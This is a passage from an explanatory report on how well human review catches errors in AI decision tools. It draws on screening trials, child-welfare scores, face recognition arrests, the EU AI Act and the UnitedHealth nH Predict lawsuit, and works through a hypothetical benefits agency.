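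Participants saw only the nine facts about each pupil that the model used. They received no feedback on their accuracy and were not told which predictions were far off. The result is strong evidence against adding reviewers who have no expertise and no extra information, but much weaker evidence about how a caseworker with the claimant's file would perform.

### The average across hundreds of experiments

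*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis that combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measures differences in standard deviations so that different outcomes, such as diagnostic accuracy and text quality, can be compared. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a medium to large gain. But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI.

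The outcome depended on which of the two was stronger. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46 compared with the people alone. Where the AI was better, the combination fell 0.54 short of the AI. One research team found both patterns with the same design and an equally accurate AI:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
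| Identifying birds in photos | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when the AI is wrong. People who are little better than chance at spotting fake reviews cannot tell which of the AI's answers to reject.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated the exercise for generative AI, such as chatbots, in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers. The pattern is similar, with people and AI together showing a gain of 0.53 over people alone but a shortfall of 0.35 against the better of people alone and AI alone. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage themselves, so some errors in the data probably remain. Individual results also vary widely, so the average is a poor guide to any particular workplace.

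Only 171 of the 1,955 results in the new analysis include a measure of how the AI performed on its own. The other 91% can show that AI helped people, but not whether people improved on the AI's performance. Organisations that test only whether their staff do better with a tool can't tell whether their staff do better than the tool alone.

### Breast screening in Sweden

The largest trial of people working with AI in medicine, Sweden's MASAI trial, had good results. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to two kinds of breast screening between April 2021 and December 2022. In the standard method, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, an AI system sent each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them detect suspicious findings.

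*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the final results. The main measure was interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose between two screenings or within two years after the last one.

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
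| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance. The researchers set out to show that the AI method was no more than 20% worse. The method narrowly met that test, because the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant and came without more false alarms. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, radiologists also had 44% less reading to do.

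These results show that radiologists with AI can do at least as well as radiologists without it, but not how often the radiologists corrected the AI, because no group had its mammograms read by AI alone. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI in clinical work, finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, where the system marks findings in images and the doctor can look at the same spot.

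### Child-welfare screeners and the faulty scores

Call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016 a tool has given them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on public records about the family. The county later discovered that a fault had fed wrong data into the tool, so workers had seen wrong scores in some cases. Giving workers wrong scores on purpose, as an experiment, would be unethical. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the score workers saw with the score the tool should have produced, in 11,802 reports from before and after the launch.

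The workers investigated about 45% of reports both before and after the tool's launch, but afterwards they chose more of the high-scoring ones. They still used their own judgment. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, and around 30% of the rest. The visits that followed support these choices. Social workers opened a case for more than half of the families whose score had been too low, and for 15% of the others in that range.

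Workers found it harder to override scores that were too high. If the tool marked a report for "mandatory" investigation, a worker needed a supervisor's approval to drop it. Workers investigated 66% of all reports with that mark, and 57% of those that should not have had it. Below the highest scores, workers treated reports with inflated scores much like reports with correct ones.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think two things helped. The workers could hear the call and open the original records, where the correct data were still visible. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and staff hired later might not do as well. The study could not test either explanation, because it looked back at past decisions. Most of the wrong scores were also close to the right ones, and "right" here means only what the model would have estimated without the fault.

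### What separates success from failure

Independent evidence seems to matter most. The Allegheny workers had the call and the records, while the Zurich participants and the professionals in the hiring and lending experiment had no information beyond what the model used. But evidence is not enough, since the Greek teachers had the right answer on the page and still left much of the error uncorrected.

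Reviewers' own skill at the task also matters. Radiologists in Sweden and call workers in Pennsylvania knew how to do the job before they had AI, and people were better than the AI at the bird task on their own. Where the AI was stronger, as with the hotel reviews, people mostly made the results less accurate.

How people and AI divide the work may also affect the results. In the Swedish trial, the AI helped decide how much attention each mammogram received, so radiologists did more than approve or reject a finished answer. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, although those experiments may also differ in other ways.

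The benefits agency is in a fairly good position by these standards, because a caseworker recalculates the entitlement from wage and household records, and the answer is usually either right or wrong. The direction of the error is less favourable. A wrong flag accuses someone, like the harsh grades in Greece, where the AI label made teachers correct a grade less only when it was too harsh. It also overstates a risk, like the inflated scores in Allegheny, which workers were worse at spotting than scores that were too low.

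### Systems that outperform their reviewers

If a system is more accurate than the people who check it, their corrections may do more harm than good. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* illustrates this with an imaginary diagnostic tool that is right in 90% of cases, while doctors are right in 80%. Suppose each diagnosis is a yes or no, and the doctor and the tool make their mistakes independently. In 100 cases they disagree 26 times, and the tool is right in 18 of these and the doctor in 8. A doctor who overrides the tool at every disagreement lowers accuracy from 90% to 80%. Accuracy rises above 90% only if the doctor reverses more wrong diagnoses than correct ones.

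Catching mistakes gets harder as the tool improves. If the tool is right 99% of the time, the doctor is right in only about one in 26 disagreements. People also check less carefully when a system is nearly always right. The 2024 meta-analysis covers experiments published before July 2023. AI systems have become far more capable since then, so reviewers in many tasks now check stronger systems than those studied.

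The same thing can happen to reviewers who are better than the system at judging a single case. Suppose the benefits agency buys a model that still finds 1,600 overpayments but wrongly flags only 0.1% of correct claims, and the agency's caseworkers judge 90% of flagged claims correctly.

| | Present model | Improved model |
|---|---|---|
| Right flags | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Wrong flags | 4,900 | 98 |
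| Wrong flags that caseworkers clear | 4,410 | 88 |
| Right flags that caseworkers clear by mistake | 160 | 160 |
| Hours of checking | 13,000 | 3,396 |

With the present model, checking corrects 4,410 errors and adds 160. With the improved model, it corrects 88 and adds 160, so checking increases the total number of errors. But the errors are not equally serious, because a wrong demand for repayment can push someone into debt, while a missed overpayment costs the agency money. Leaving staff time aside, checking is still worthwhile if a wrong demand does about twice as much damage as a missed overpayment. A benefits agency could reasonably take that view, but it would have to say so, because accuracy alone would no longer justify the checks.

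A system that is accurate on average can still fail badly when its data are wrong or incomplete, because its average comes mostly from ordinary cases. In Allegheny, the workers were useful because a technical fault had corrupted some scores, which no test of the model before launch would have predicted. Greek teachers made a similar point when they asked whether an AI could take a student's illness into account. Human review helps in unusual cases only if reviewers can recognise them, which the Zurich participants could not do.

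**Errors that people and systems do not share.** In the diagnostic tool example, the doctor is right in 8 of the 10 cases that the tool gets wrong, so combining their answers perfectly would give 98% accuracy. If the doctor also got all 10 wrong, no combination could exceed 90%, however carefully the doctor checked. A less accurate reviewer can therefore add more than a more accurate one who makes the same mistakes as the system. Automation bias weakens this argument, because a doctor who adopts the tool's answer also adopts its errors.

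ScreenTrustCAD, another breast screening trial that *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* covers, offers a rare direct comparison of AI with and without a radiologist. One radiologist with AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, and AI alone found 2% fewer. The researchers judged both methods to be no worse than two radiologists, within the margin they had set. The radiologist seems to have helped find more cancers, but the uncertainty ranges overlap. Doctors also have to avoid recalling healthy women, which these figures don't measure.

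**Accountability.** People may want a person to answer for a decision even if that person does not make it more accurate. In-Mind lists transparency and the ability to contest a decision among the possible purposes of oversight, and criticises the EU AI Act for concentrating on reducing risk. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that people who make high-stakes decisions have a duty to exercise their own judgment, and that deferring to a system conflicts with that duty. But a doctor who cannot explain or change the tool's diagnosis is not much use to a patient who wants to challenge it. Patients may still trust the tool more because a doctor is there. The Zurich participants chose the model more often when they could adjust its predictions, although their adjustments made the results worse.

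## How can human oversight be made to work better?

Suppose the benefits agency's caseworkers review all 6,500 flags and clear 60% of the wrong ones, but also mistakenly clear 160 of the right ones.

| | Wrong flags | Right flags | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared | 2,940 | 160 | 3,100 |
| Confirmed | 1,960 | 1,440 | 3,400 |
| Total | 4,900 | 1,600 | 6,500 |

Review raises the share of flags that are right from 25% to 42%, but the agency still pursues 1,960 people who owe nothing, and they are most of the people who receive a demand. To improve review, the agency can change what caseworkers see, how much time they have, who checks their work and what happens to them when they disagree with the model. Most of the evidence on these measures comes from short online experiments, so the size of any gain in a real office is uncertain.

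### Judging the case before seeing the AI's answer

If a caseworker calculates and records the entitlement before the flag appears, they have their own figure to compare with the model's. Otherwise they start from the model's answer, as the Greek teachers started from the proposed grade. Researchers call designs that interrupt automatic acceptance in this way "cognitive forcing". *AI Watchdog* (2026), summarising earlier studies, reports that these designs reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do, at least in one-off decisions.

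Designs that encourage deliberation don't always work. The same summary describes a study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions, with 373 participants, in which three such designs failed to reduce bias, particularly among people with little interest in effortful thinking. *Is That Clear?* (2026) notes that these designs can reduce over-reliance even when users rate them poorly, so a staff satisfaction survey is a bad way to choose between screens.

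In the benefits agency, hiding the flag isn't enough, because caseworkers know that every file in their queue was flagged. The agency could mix in claims that the model passed, which it has to sample anyway to find missed overpayments. It should also record each caseworker's answer before and after they see the flag. If caseworkers often change a correct calculation to match the flag, that is evidence of automation bias that the final decisions alone would not reveal.

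### Evidence instead of a verdict

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), then at Google DeepMind, asked online participants to judge whether AI-written sentences were accurate. They gave some participants an AI assistant and compared ten versions of what it displayed, focusing on the sentences where the AI was least sure. On these sentences, showing only search results and quoted passages helped people when the AI was right and did not mislead them when it was wrong. Also showing the AI's explanation, verdict and confidence led people to rely on it too much. As participants improved with practice, however, the evidence stopped helping and the fuller versions made their judgments worse.

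In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants who saw the AI's two most likely answers were 17.4 percentage points more accurate on questions the AI got right, but not significantly more accurate on those it got wrong. *Is That Clear?* cites research by Kim and colleagues in which explanations increased people's reliance on a chatbot, while links to sources helped them reject its wrong answers.

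Explanations meant to reduce over-reliance can make wrong advice more convincing. The EDPS cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants. Their choices got worse when an incorrect recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some participants also saw what the AI had concluded from the photos and from the specifications separately, and some saw a written explanation. Adding both cut the share of wrong advice that participants overrode from 43.8% to 35.4%. Explanations still improved accuracy overall, because they led people to follow more of the advice, most of which was right. Participants also took agreement between the two conclusions as a sign that the advice was correct, although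 it was no more accurate in those cases.

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, suggest why explanations can lead people to follow wrong AI advice. Their 200 participants judged whether cars cost more than $15,000, with advice that was wrong half the time. People who found the AI more transparent thought it more competent and held it more responsible for the result, and both beliefs were associated with following more wrong advice. Transparency also had a smaller direct effect in the opposite direction. The evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers randomised the explanations but not the beliefs, and the correlation between seeing an explanation and following wrong advice was just 0.11. The stakes were also low.

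An explanation is most useful if it makes checking easier. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI took less effort than doing the task alone. For example, telling a caseworker that a claimant has "irregular income" gives them nothing to check, whereas telling them that an employer reported wages for March that the claim omits directs them to one line of one record.

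### Limits on caseload

A full recalculation takes two hours, so an agency with a small budget will look for something shorter.

| Time per flag | Hours a year | Full-time caseworkers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | about 540 | 0.3 |
| 30 minutes | 3,250 | 2 |
| 2 hours | 13,000 | 8 |

Suppose caseworkers clear 60% of the wrong flags when they spend 30 minutes on each case, and a full recalculation would clear 90%. The 30-minute reviews take 3,250 hours and spare 2,940 people a wrongful demand, at about 1.1 hours each. Full recalculation takes another 9,750 hours and spares another 1,470 people, at 6.6 hours each. That is a lot of staff time, but someone who has to disprove a debt could easily lose as much time, as well as the money. Five minutes is enough to open a file but probably not to compare wage records with a claim, so five-minute reviews would save 2,700 hours but could lose most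 of the benefit of review.

The limit also needs a rule for busy days. If daily flags jump from 26 to 90, two caseworkers' time for each flag falls from 30 minutes to less than nine. The agency should let the extra flags wait, with no effect on payments, or raise the model's cut-off. The EDPS cites a 2017 study that found automation bias can be worse under time pressure, when people are less likely to look for contradictory information. Research hasn't established a safe number of minutes for reviewing a benefit claim, so the agency would have to test several limits itself.

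Another way to save time is to send people only the doubtful cases. Jain and colleagues gave people the 280 sentences out of 1,918 on which the AI was least confident. The AI got 60.5% of these right, while the majority view of unaided participants was right on 71.3%. When people handled these sentences with the help of the evidence display and the AI handled the rest, overall accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. The benefits agency could use scores in this way to drop its weakest flags without human review. It should not use them to confirm the strongest, because those claimants would receive a demand that no human had considered.

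### Random samples and second reviewers

The agency can estimate how many overpayments it misses by checking a random sample of the claims that the model passed, but this recovers little money. Checking 1,000 claims takes 2,000 hours and finds about four overpayments, which is only enough to conclude that the model misses between about 100 and 950 a year.

Rechecking only a sample of confirmed flags takes less time. Rechecking 200 of the 3,400 takes 400 hours and would estimate the 42% to within about seven points. The EDPS warns that sampling usually happens after decisions have taken effect, and that it does not protect people whose cases are not drawn. It recommends samples that represent different groups, and more checks where the system's confidence is lower. If a sample reveals an unreliable reviewer, the agency needs a way to reopen that reviewer's other decisions, which the ICO expects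 organisations to have.

A second reviewer can work after the first or in parallel. In parallel, neither knows the other's answer, so the second cannot simply defer to the first. Jain and colleagues provide some evidence that pooling separate judgments helps. Individual participants judged 75.1% of the sentences correctly, while the majority view was correct for 80.6%. These majorities were based on an average of 5.5 ratings, so two reviewers would probably gain less.

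For the benefits agency, the sequential version looks efficient. Caseworkers spend 30 minutes on each flag and a colleague then fully recalculates the 3,400 they uphold, which takes 10,050 hours in total, compared with 13,000 to recalculate every flag once. If the colleague clears 90% of the remaining wrong flags, only 196 people are wrongly pursued. This estimate is optimistic, since the wrong flags that get through a first check are likely to be the difficult ones. Assuming the same 10% error rate, the second check would also clear another 144 right flags by mistake.

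### A second AI model as checker

A second model could check every flag with almost no staff time. Suppose that, like the first model, it wrongly flags 5% of correct claims and catches 80% of overpaid ones, and that the agency drops any flag the second model does not repeat. If the two models make mistakes independently, only 245 of the 4,900 wrong flags would remain, alongside 1,280 right ones, so 84% of the remaining flags would be right.

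The calculation fails if the models tend to make the same errors. If the cause of the first model's error also makes the second wrong in half of the 4,900 cases, about 2,570 wrong flags remain. This is likely when both models learn from the same past cases. If both treat irregular income as a warning sign, the second will confirm many of the wrong flags against people with several part-time jobs.

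Before relying on the second model, the agency can measure how often it repeats the first model's mistakes. The agency's pre-launch test sample of 1,000 recalculated claims contains about 49 wrong flags. A second model whose errors were independent would repeat two or three of them. If it repeats 25, its agreement with the first model is much weaker evidence than it seems.

A language model that reads the whole file could use evidence the first model never received, but it may also defer to the first model's output. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) tests whether a language model that audits code for security relies too much on a scanning tool's assurances. It also tries remedies borrowed from research on people, such as making the model commit to a view first. The evidence on AI checkers in decisions about people is thinner. A sensible precaution is to withhold the first model's flag from the second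 model until the second has given its own answer. Even then, the second model's agreement would not count as human involvement.

### Planted cases and override rates

A planted case is one with a known answer that the organisation puts into a reviewer's normal queue. In airport security, according to the EDPS, software inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and tells screeners at once whether they spotted them, which keeps them attentive and gives them feedback. The ICO suggests a similar exercise, called mystery shopping, in which a reviewer who disagrees with the AI receives deliberately misleading information.

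The benefits agency can reuse the 49 wrong flags and 16 right ones from its test sample by changing the names and planting the cases in the queues of caseworkers who have not seen them. It must remove the planted cases before any letter goes out. It needs both wrong and right flags because a caseworker who clears everything would catch every wrong one.

Small tests give imprecise results. If a caseworker catches 30 of 50 planted errors, the best estimate of their true rate is 60%, but it could be between about 46% and 74%. A colleague who catches 35 may be no better. To narrow the range to five points either way, the agency would need about 370 planted errors per caseworker, more than a tenth of the flags one person can review in a year at 30 minutes each. It makes more sense to judge the team on pooled results and use individual results for training. The EDPS reports that exposing people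 to the system's failures during training can reduce automation bias.

The override rate takes no extra work to collect but is much less informative. The caseworkers in the table above clear 48% of flags. If they chose those flags at random, they would remove about 2,340 wrong flags and 760 right ones, and 25% of the remaining flags would be right, the same as without review.

A low override rate alone doesn't show whether human oversight is working. According to the EDPS, an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The officers may have deferred to the tool, or it may usually have been right.

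A target for overrides would not help, because staff could meet it by rejecting good advice. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, most of the advice that people overrode was correct. The agency needs the four numbers inside the table, which it can estimate only from cases with known answers.

### Protection for staff who override

Poland's public employment service used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much support they received. Advisers could override the category, but the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited this because they feared scrutiny from above. Such pressure can make a formal power to override useless, and there is little evidence about which protections against it work.

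Paying people for accuracy may improve oversight somewhat. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), payment made participants more likely to override AI advice but did little to restore their willingness to admit uncertainty. In one study, about 35% of answers were "I don't know" without AI advice, compared with 1% with it. Payment raised the share with AI advice to only 7%.

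The benefits agency could therefore reward staff for accuracy instead of for recovering overpayments. It could also add a third option to the screen, "cannot establish", which would stop the letter and pass the file to a colleague. A manager who reverses an override should have to give a written reason. The ICO also wants reviewers to be independent and able to influence senior decisions, with reporting lines that reflect this. The EDPS recommends examining the alerts, procedures and workload before blaming a reviewer for missing an error.

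### Detroit's face recognition rules

Detroit police already had human checks on face recognition when they wrongly arrested Porcha Woodruff in 2023. BridgeDetroit reports that a 2019 policy required an analyst to verify any match and a supervisor to approve it, and barred arrests based on a match alone.

The earlier case of Robert Williams shows how an arrest could satisfy a rule like this and still be wrong. The software suggested Williams as a possible match for a man who had stolen from a shop in 2018. Police then showed six photos to an employee who had not witnessed the theft, and the employee picked Williams. Both the match and the lineup depended on Williams's resemblance to the man on the video, so they were not independent pieces of evidence. The ACLU (2024), the civil liberties group that represented Williams, calls this a "rigged lineup".

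Williams sued, and the city settled. The settlement is attached to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024). It commits the police to a sequence of checks:

1. Officers may request a search only with a still image, and only for a violent crime or first-degree home invasion. An examiner must reject unsuitable images.
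2. A second examiner and a supervisor must sign off any lead. The report must disclose whatever may make the match unreliable, such as poor lighting.
3. Before a photo lineup, a supervisor must confirm that independent, reliable evidence links the suspect to the crime. Only someone who saw the suspect in person may view the lineup, and the officer who runs it must not know who the suspect is.
4. An arrest needs further independent evidence beyond the lead and the lineup, and two commanding officers must approve it in writing.

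Breaking the face recognition rules counts as major misconduct, and the stated penalty is dismissal. The police report their searches to a civilian board every week. The court can enforce the settlement until June 2028, and the department may not propose weaker rules before then.

BridgeDetroit reports that Detroit police made 28 facial recognition searches in 2024 and nine in 2025, 91% fewer than in 2023, and that the department attributes the decline to the new rules. The Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2025) lists one lead from those nine searches and no policy violations.

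These figures show that the rules reduced exposure to the tool's errors, but not that officers now judge matches better. The department has no data on how many searches led to arrests or convictions, and nine searches are too few to estimate an error rate. The figures do not show whether any crimes went unsolved because officers searched less. The settlement also required an audit of past arrests, which the department said it had finished, but it did not immediately give BridgeDetroit a summary.

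Written policies without such sign-offs may do little. Angela Lipps, a Tennessee woman, spent six months in jail over bank thefts in North Dakota, where she says she had never been. Her lawsuit alleges that a Fargo detective sought a warrant based on an uncorroborated facial recognition match, although policies of the state and of neighbouring West Fargo, whose police held the software licence, prohibited relying on a match alone (Biometric Update, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*). She is seeking $10 million (ABC News, *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match*, 2026).

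In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky let a similar lawsuit proceed, writing that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" (ID Tech, *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026). The court has not yet decided whether the detective did what the plaintiff alleges.

The benefits agency could adopt the central Detroit rule at little cost. It would demand repayment only if the caseworker names the record that proves the overpayment. Neither the flag nor a second model's agreement would count as proof.

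### Can the law require people to resist automation bias?

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (*Automation Bias in the AI Act*, 2025) believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias explicitly. The Act names no other bias, so it does not cover algorithm aversion.

Laux and Ruschemeier think Article 14 of the EU AI Act should require providers to take measures that make automation bias less likely. They argue that a warning in the manual is not enough if it changes nothing, because the article also requires oversight to be effective. But the text mentions only awareness of the bias, so a provider could read it as requiring just a warning, and researchers still disagree about the bias's causes and remedies. Providers who push too hard against it may also make overseers reject correct outputs,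 which can harm people.

The Act also places the duty on the provider, which controls only some of the causes of automation bias. The provider designs the screen and writes the instructions, while the deployer sets the workload, training and working environment. Article 26 requires deployers to ensure that overseers have competence, training and support, but it does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Articles 14 and 26 together oblige deployers to address the causes they control, an interpretation they call plausible but not certain.

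Proving a breach would be difficult. One wrong decision doesn't establish bias, since careful people also make mistakes, and in some fields people disagree about the right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring tool that selects three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's selection rate is 75% of the men's, below a provider's 80% threshold, but the deployer might still judge the process fair. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who examine working conditions and the time stamps of decisions. Records of planted cases, or of calculations that caseworkers changed after seeing a flag, would be stronger evidence because they cover many decisions with known answers.

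Article 14 also does not cover every listed system. A provider can sometimes argue that a listed system is not high-risk because it does not replace or influence a human assessment. Article 14 then does not apply, even if automation bias leads people to follow the system anyway. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that providers who claim this exception should first have to check their safeguards against automation bias.

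The duties fall on organisations, so the Act does not require an individual caseworker to be free of bias. A regulator can check time limits, access to records and test results much more easily than a caseworker's state of mind. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards for the Act should refer to the current state of research, and say the "gold standard" would be to test each oversight arrangement for automation bias. They doubt that legislators would impose such a costly test on every high-risk system. In the benefits agency, reviewing 50 planted cases at 30 minutes each would take a caseworker 25 hours.

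## What do appeals achieve?

After caseworkers have reviewed every flag, the benefits agency still demands money from 1,960 people who owe nothing. Those who appeal can get the demand cancelled. Successful appeals also show the agency where its system makes mistakes, because each one is a case that both the model and the caseworker got wrong.

Suppose one in five of the 1,960 people appeals and wins. The agency cancels 392 demands and leaves 1,568 standing. It now knows of 392 wrong flags, eight times as many as the 49 in its pre-launch test. If 150 of them involve wages that an employer reported late, the agency has found a fault in its data and can look for other people it affected. Staff will notice this pattern only if they record why each appeal succeeded, including whether the claimant sent new evidence or the proof was already in the file. Appeals don't reveal overpayments that the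 agency missed.

An appeal protects a claimant less than a proper review before the decision takes effect. The claimant has to understand the letter, find the evidence and meet the deadline, and may have to start repaying in the meantime.

### Explanation, correction and human review

| Rules | What a person can ask for | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Timely human review and a chance to appeal | Only "when appropriate", and the public cannot enforce it |
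| UK Articles 22A to 22D | Information about the decision, a chance to respond, human intervention and a way to contest it | Only for significant decisions without meaningful human involvement |
| Colorado SB 26-189, from 1 January 2027 | An explanation, correction of personal data and human review | Review only where commercially reasonable, and enforcement is on hold |

A claimant whose federal agency offers no appeal would need a right under the law that governs the benefit itself.

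The UK safeguards have a different weakness. If a manager rejects a job applicant after a five-second glance, the applicant is entitled to human intervention because the glance was not meaningful involvement. But an employer who believes the manager made the decision will not offer it, and the applicant does not know how long the manager looked.

Colorado's law comes closer to solving this problem. As DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains, companies must tell people about a covered tool before using it. After an adverse outcome, they must explain the tool's role and offer meaningful human review. A company that turns down thousands of applicants for one job could argue that reviewing them all is not commercially reasonable. Applicants cannot sue under this law if a company refuses, and the attorney general must let a company fix any correctable violation unless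 it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. California lets people opt out of such tools unless the business offers an appeal to a human.

The explanation largely determines whether the other rights are useful. A claimant who learns only that they were overpaid doesn't know what to dispute. If the letter gives the wages the agency counted for March, they can send a payslip. Someone new also needs to decide the appeal, because a caseworker who rereads the same file with the flag still on the screen is likely to reach the same answer.

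### The nH Predict lawsuit

Medicare Advantage plans are private health plans that contract with Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people. They can pay for a stay in a skilled nursing facility, where patients who have left hospital receive nursing or therapy. naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020, manages these stays for UnitedHealth and other insurers. Its tool, nH Predict, uses the experience of similar patients to estimate how long a patient will stay, how far they will recover and what help they will need afterwards.

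Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023 (*Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*). In their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), they allege that the company used a tool called nH Predict in place of doctors. According to the plaintiffs, the tool compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million patients, and UnitedHealth stops paying on the date the tool predicts, regardless of what the patient's own doctor advises.

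Citing the health news site STAT, the plaintiffs also allege that managers set a target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length, and disciplined or dismissed staff who departed from the predictions. On a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. Staff would have had almost no freedom to disagree with the tool if managers applied the target to each patient, but more if it was an average over many patients.

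Gene Lokken, aged 91, broke a leg and an ankle in May 2022. In UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), the company admits that it covered his care from 1 to 20 July, but not the care he received after it refused to continue. The plaintiffs allege that he was still relearning to balance, and that his family paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died a year later. They say UnitedHealth rejected an appeal in August 2022 and that he died while further appeals were pending.

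Another plaintiff, Glennette Kell, won an appeal in September 2023. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth had sent her a second refusal the day before the result, and that a further appeal failed in October. UnitedHealth denies that it tells staff to issue a new refusal after each successful appeal. It accepts that the independent organisations that hear these appeals can restore a patient's benefits. The plaintiffs argue that these organisations can do no more than that, since they cannot order an insurer to change how it makes decisions.

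### UnitedHealth's defence

According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), naviHealth's roughly 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve a stay, but only doctors can refuse one. If a coordinator cannot establish that care is medically necessary, one of about 122 doctors decides from the patient's clinical information and Medicare's criteria, without relying on nH Predict. UnitedHealth says coordinators use nH Predict's predictions to arrange home care or equipment before the patient leaves, and to help set the date of their next check on whether the patient still qualifies.

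The tool could still influence refusals even if this account is entirely correct. Coverage can end when a coordinator checks the case, and that check may come sooner for a patient with a short predicted stay. A doctor would make every refusal, but the prediction would help determine when the doctor saw the case. UnitedHealth says coordinators are responsible for the schedule and set it using their clinical judgment.

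### What the court has decided

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The two remaining contract claims depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. The Cigna case involves a similar promise.

On 9 March 2026 Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to disclose a large number of documents. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) covers:

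- how nH Predict works, what UnitedHealth expected to gain from it, and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions
- policies and training for skilled-nursing claims, going back to January 2017
- the savings UnitedHealth expected from buying naviHealth
- evaluation, pay and discipline of the coordinators and doctors who make recommendations about care
- the work and membership of the company's internal AI review board
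- government investigations into its use of AI for these claims

UnitedHealth must also identify the staff who took part in refusing care to 300 members of the proposed class, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. The law firm does not expect the documents to become public.

UnitedHealth does not have to disclose nH Predict's source code, its rules, or the data and medical guidelines behind it, so the plaintiffs may learn what managers told staff to do with the predictions but be unable to test the predictions' accuracy. The central dispute is whether staff used nH Predict to make coverage decisions, and the judge did not decide it.

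A 2024 Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after the company began using the contractor naviHealth and the nH Predict tool in 2019. Because UnitedHealth adopted both at once, the increase does not show how much each contributed.

No court has found that UnitedHealth broke its promise, and as of September 2026 the court had not allowed the plaintiffs to represent a class. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave them until 31 December 2026 to ask for this and set 6 December 2027 as the approximate date by which the case should be ready for trial. Those dates may have changed, because at a hearing on 1 September Judge Elkins extended the deadline for the plaintiffs' expert evidence and told both sides to propose changes to the rest of the timetable (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota,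 *Minute Entry*, 2026).

At the same hearing, the judge let UnitedHealth add a defence based on the "filed-rate doctrine", which limits lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. This matters because the plaintiffs want compensation for more than unpaid care. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) argues that members overpaid for plans that promised a proper review of claims. On that theory, even members who never appealed could have suffered a loss.

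### The "90% error rate"

Many accounts of the case state that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. Posts presenting this as breaking news were circulating again in September 2026, according to the newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*.

The plaintiffs suing UnitedHealth allege that more than 90% of refusals are reversed on internal appeal or by administrative law judges, and they treat this as evidence that the tool is inaccurate. They make the claim "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for things they believe but cannot yet prove. UnitedHealth denies the allegation and says the figure appears to describe the whole Medicare Advantage market, including other companies' plans.

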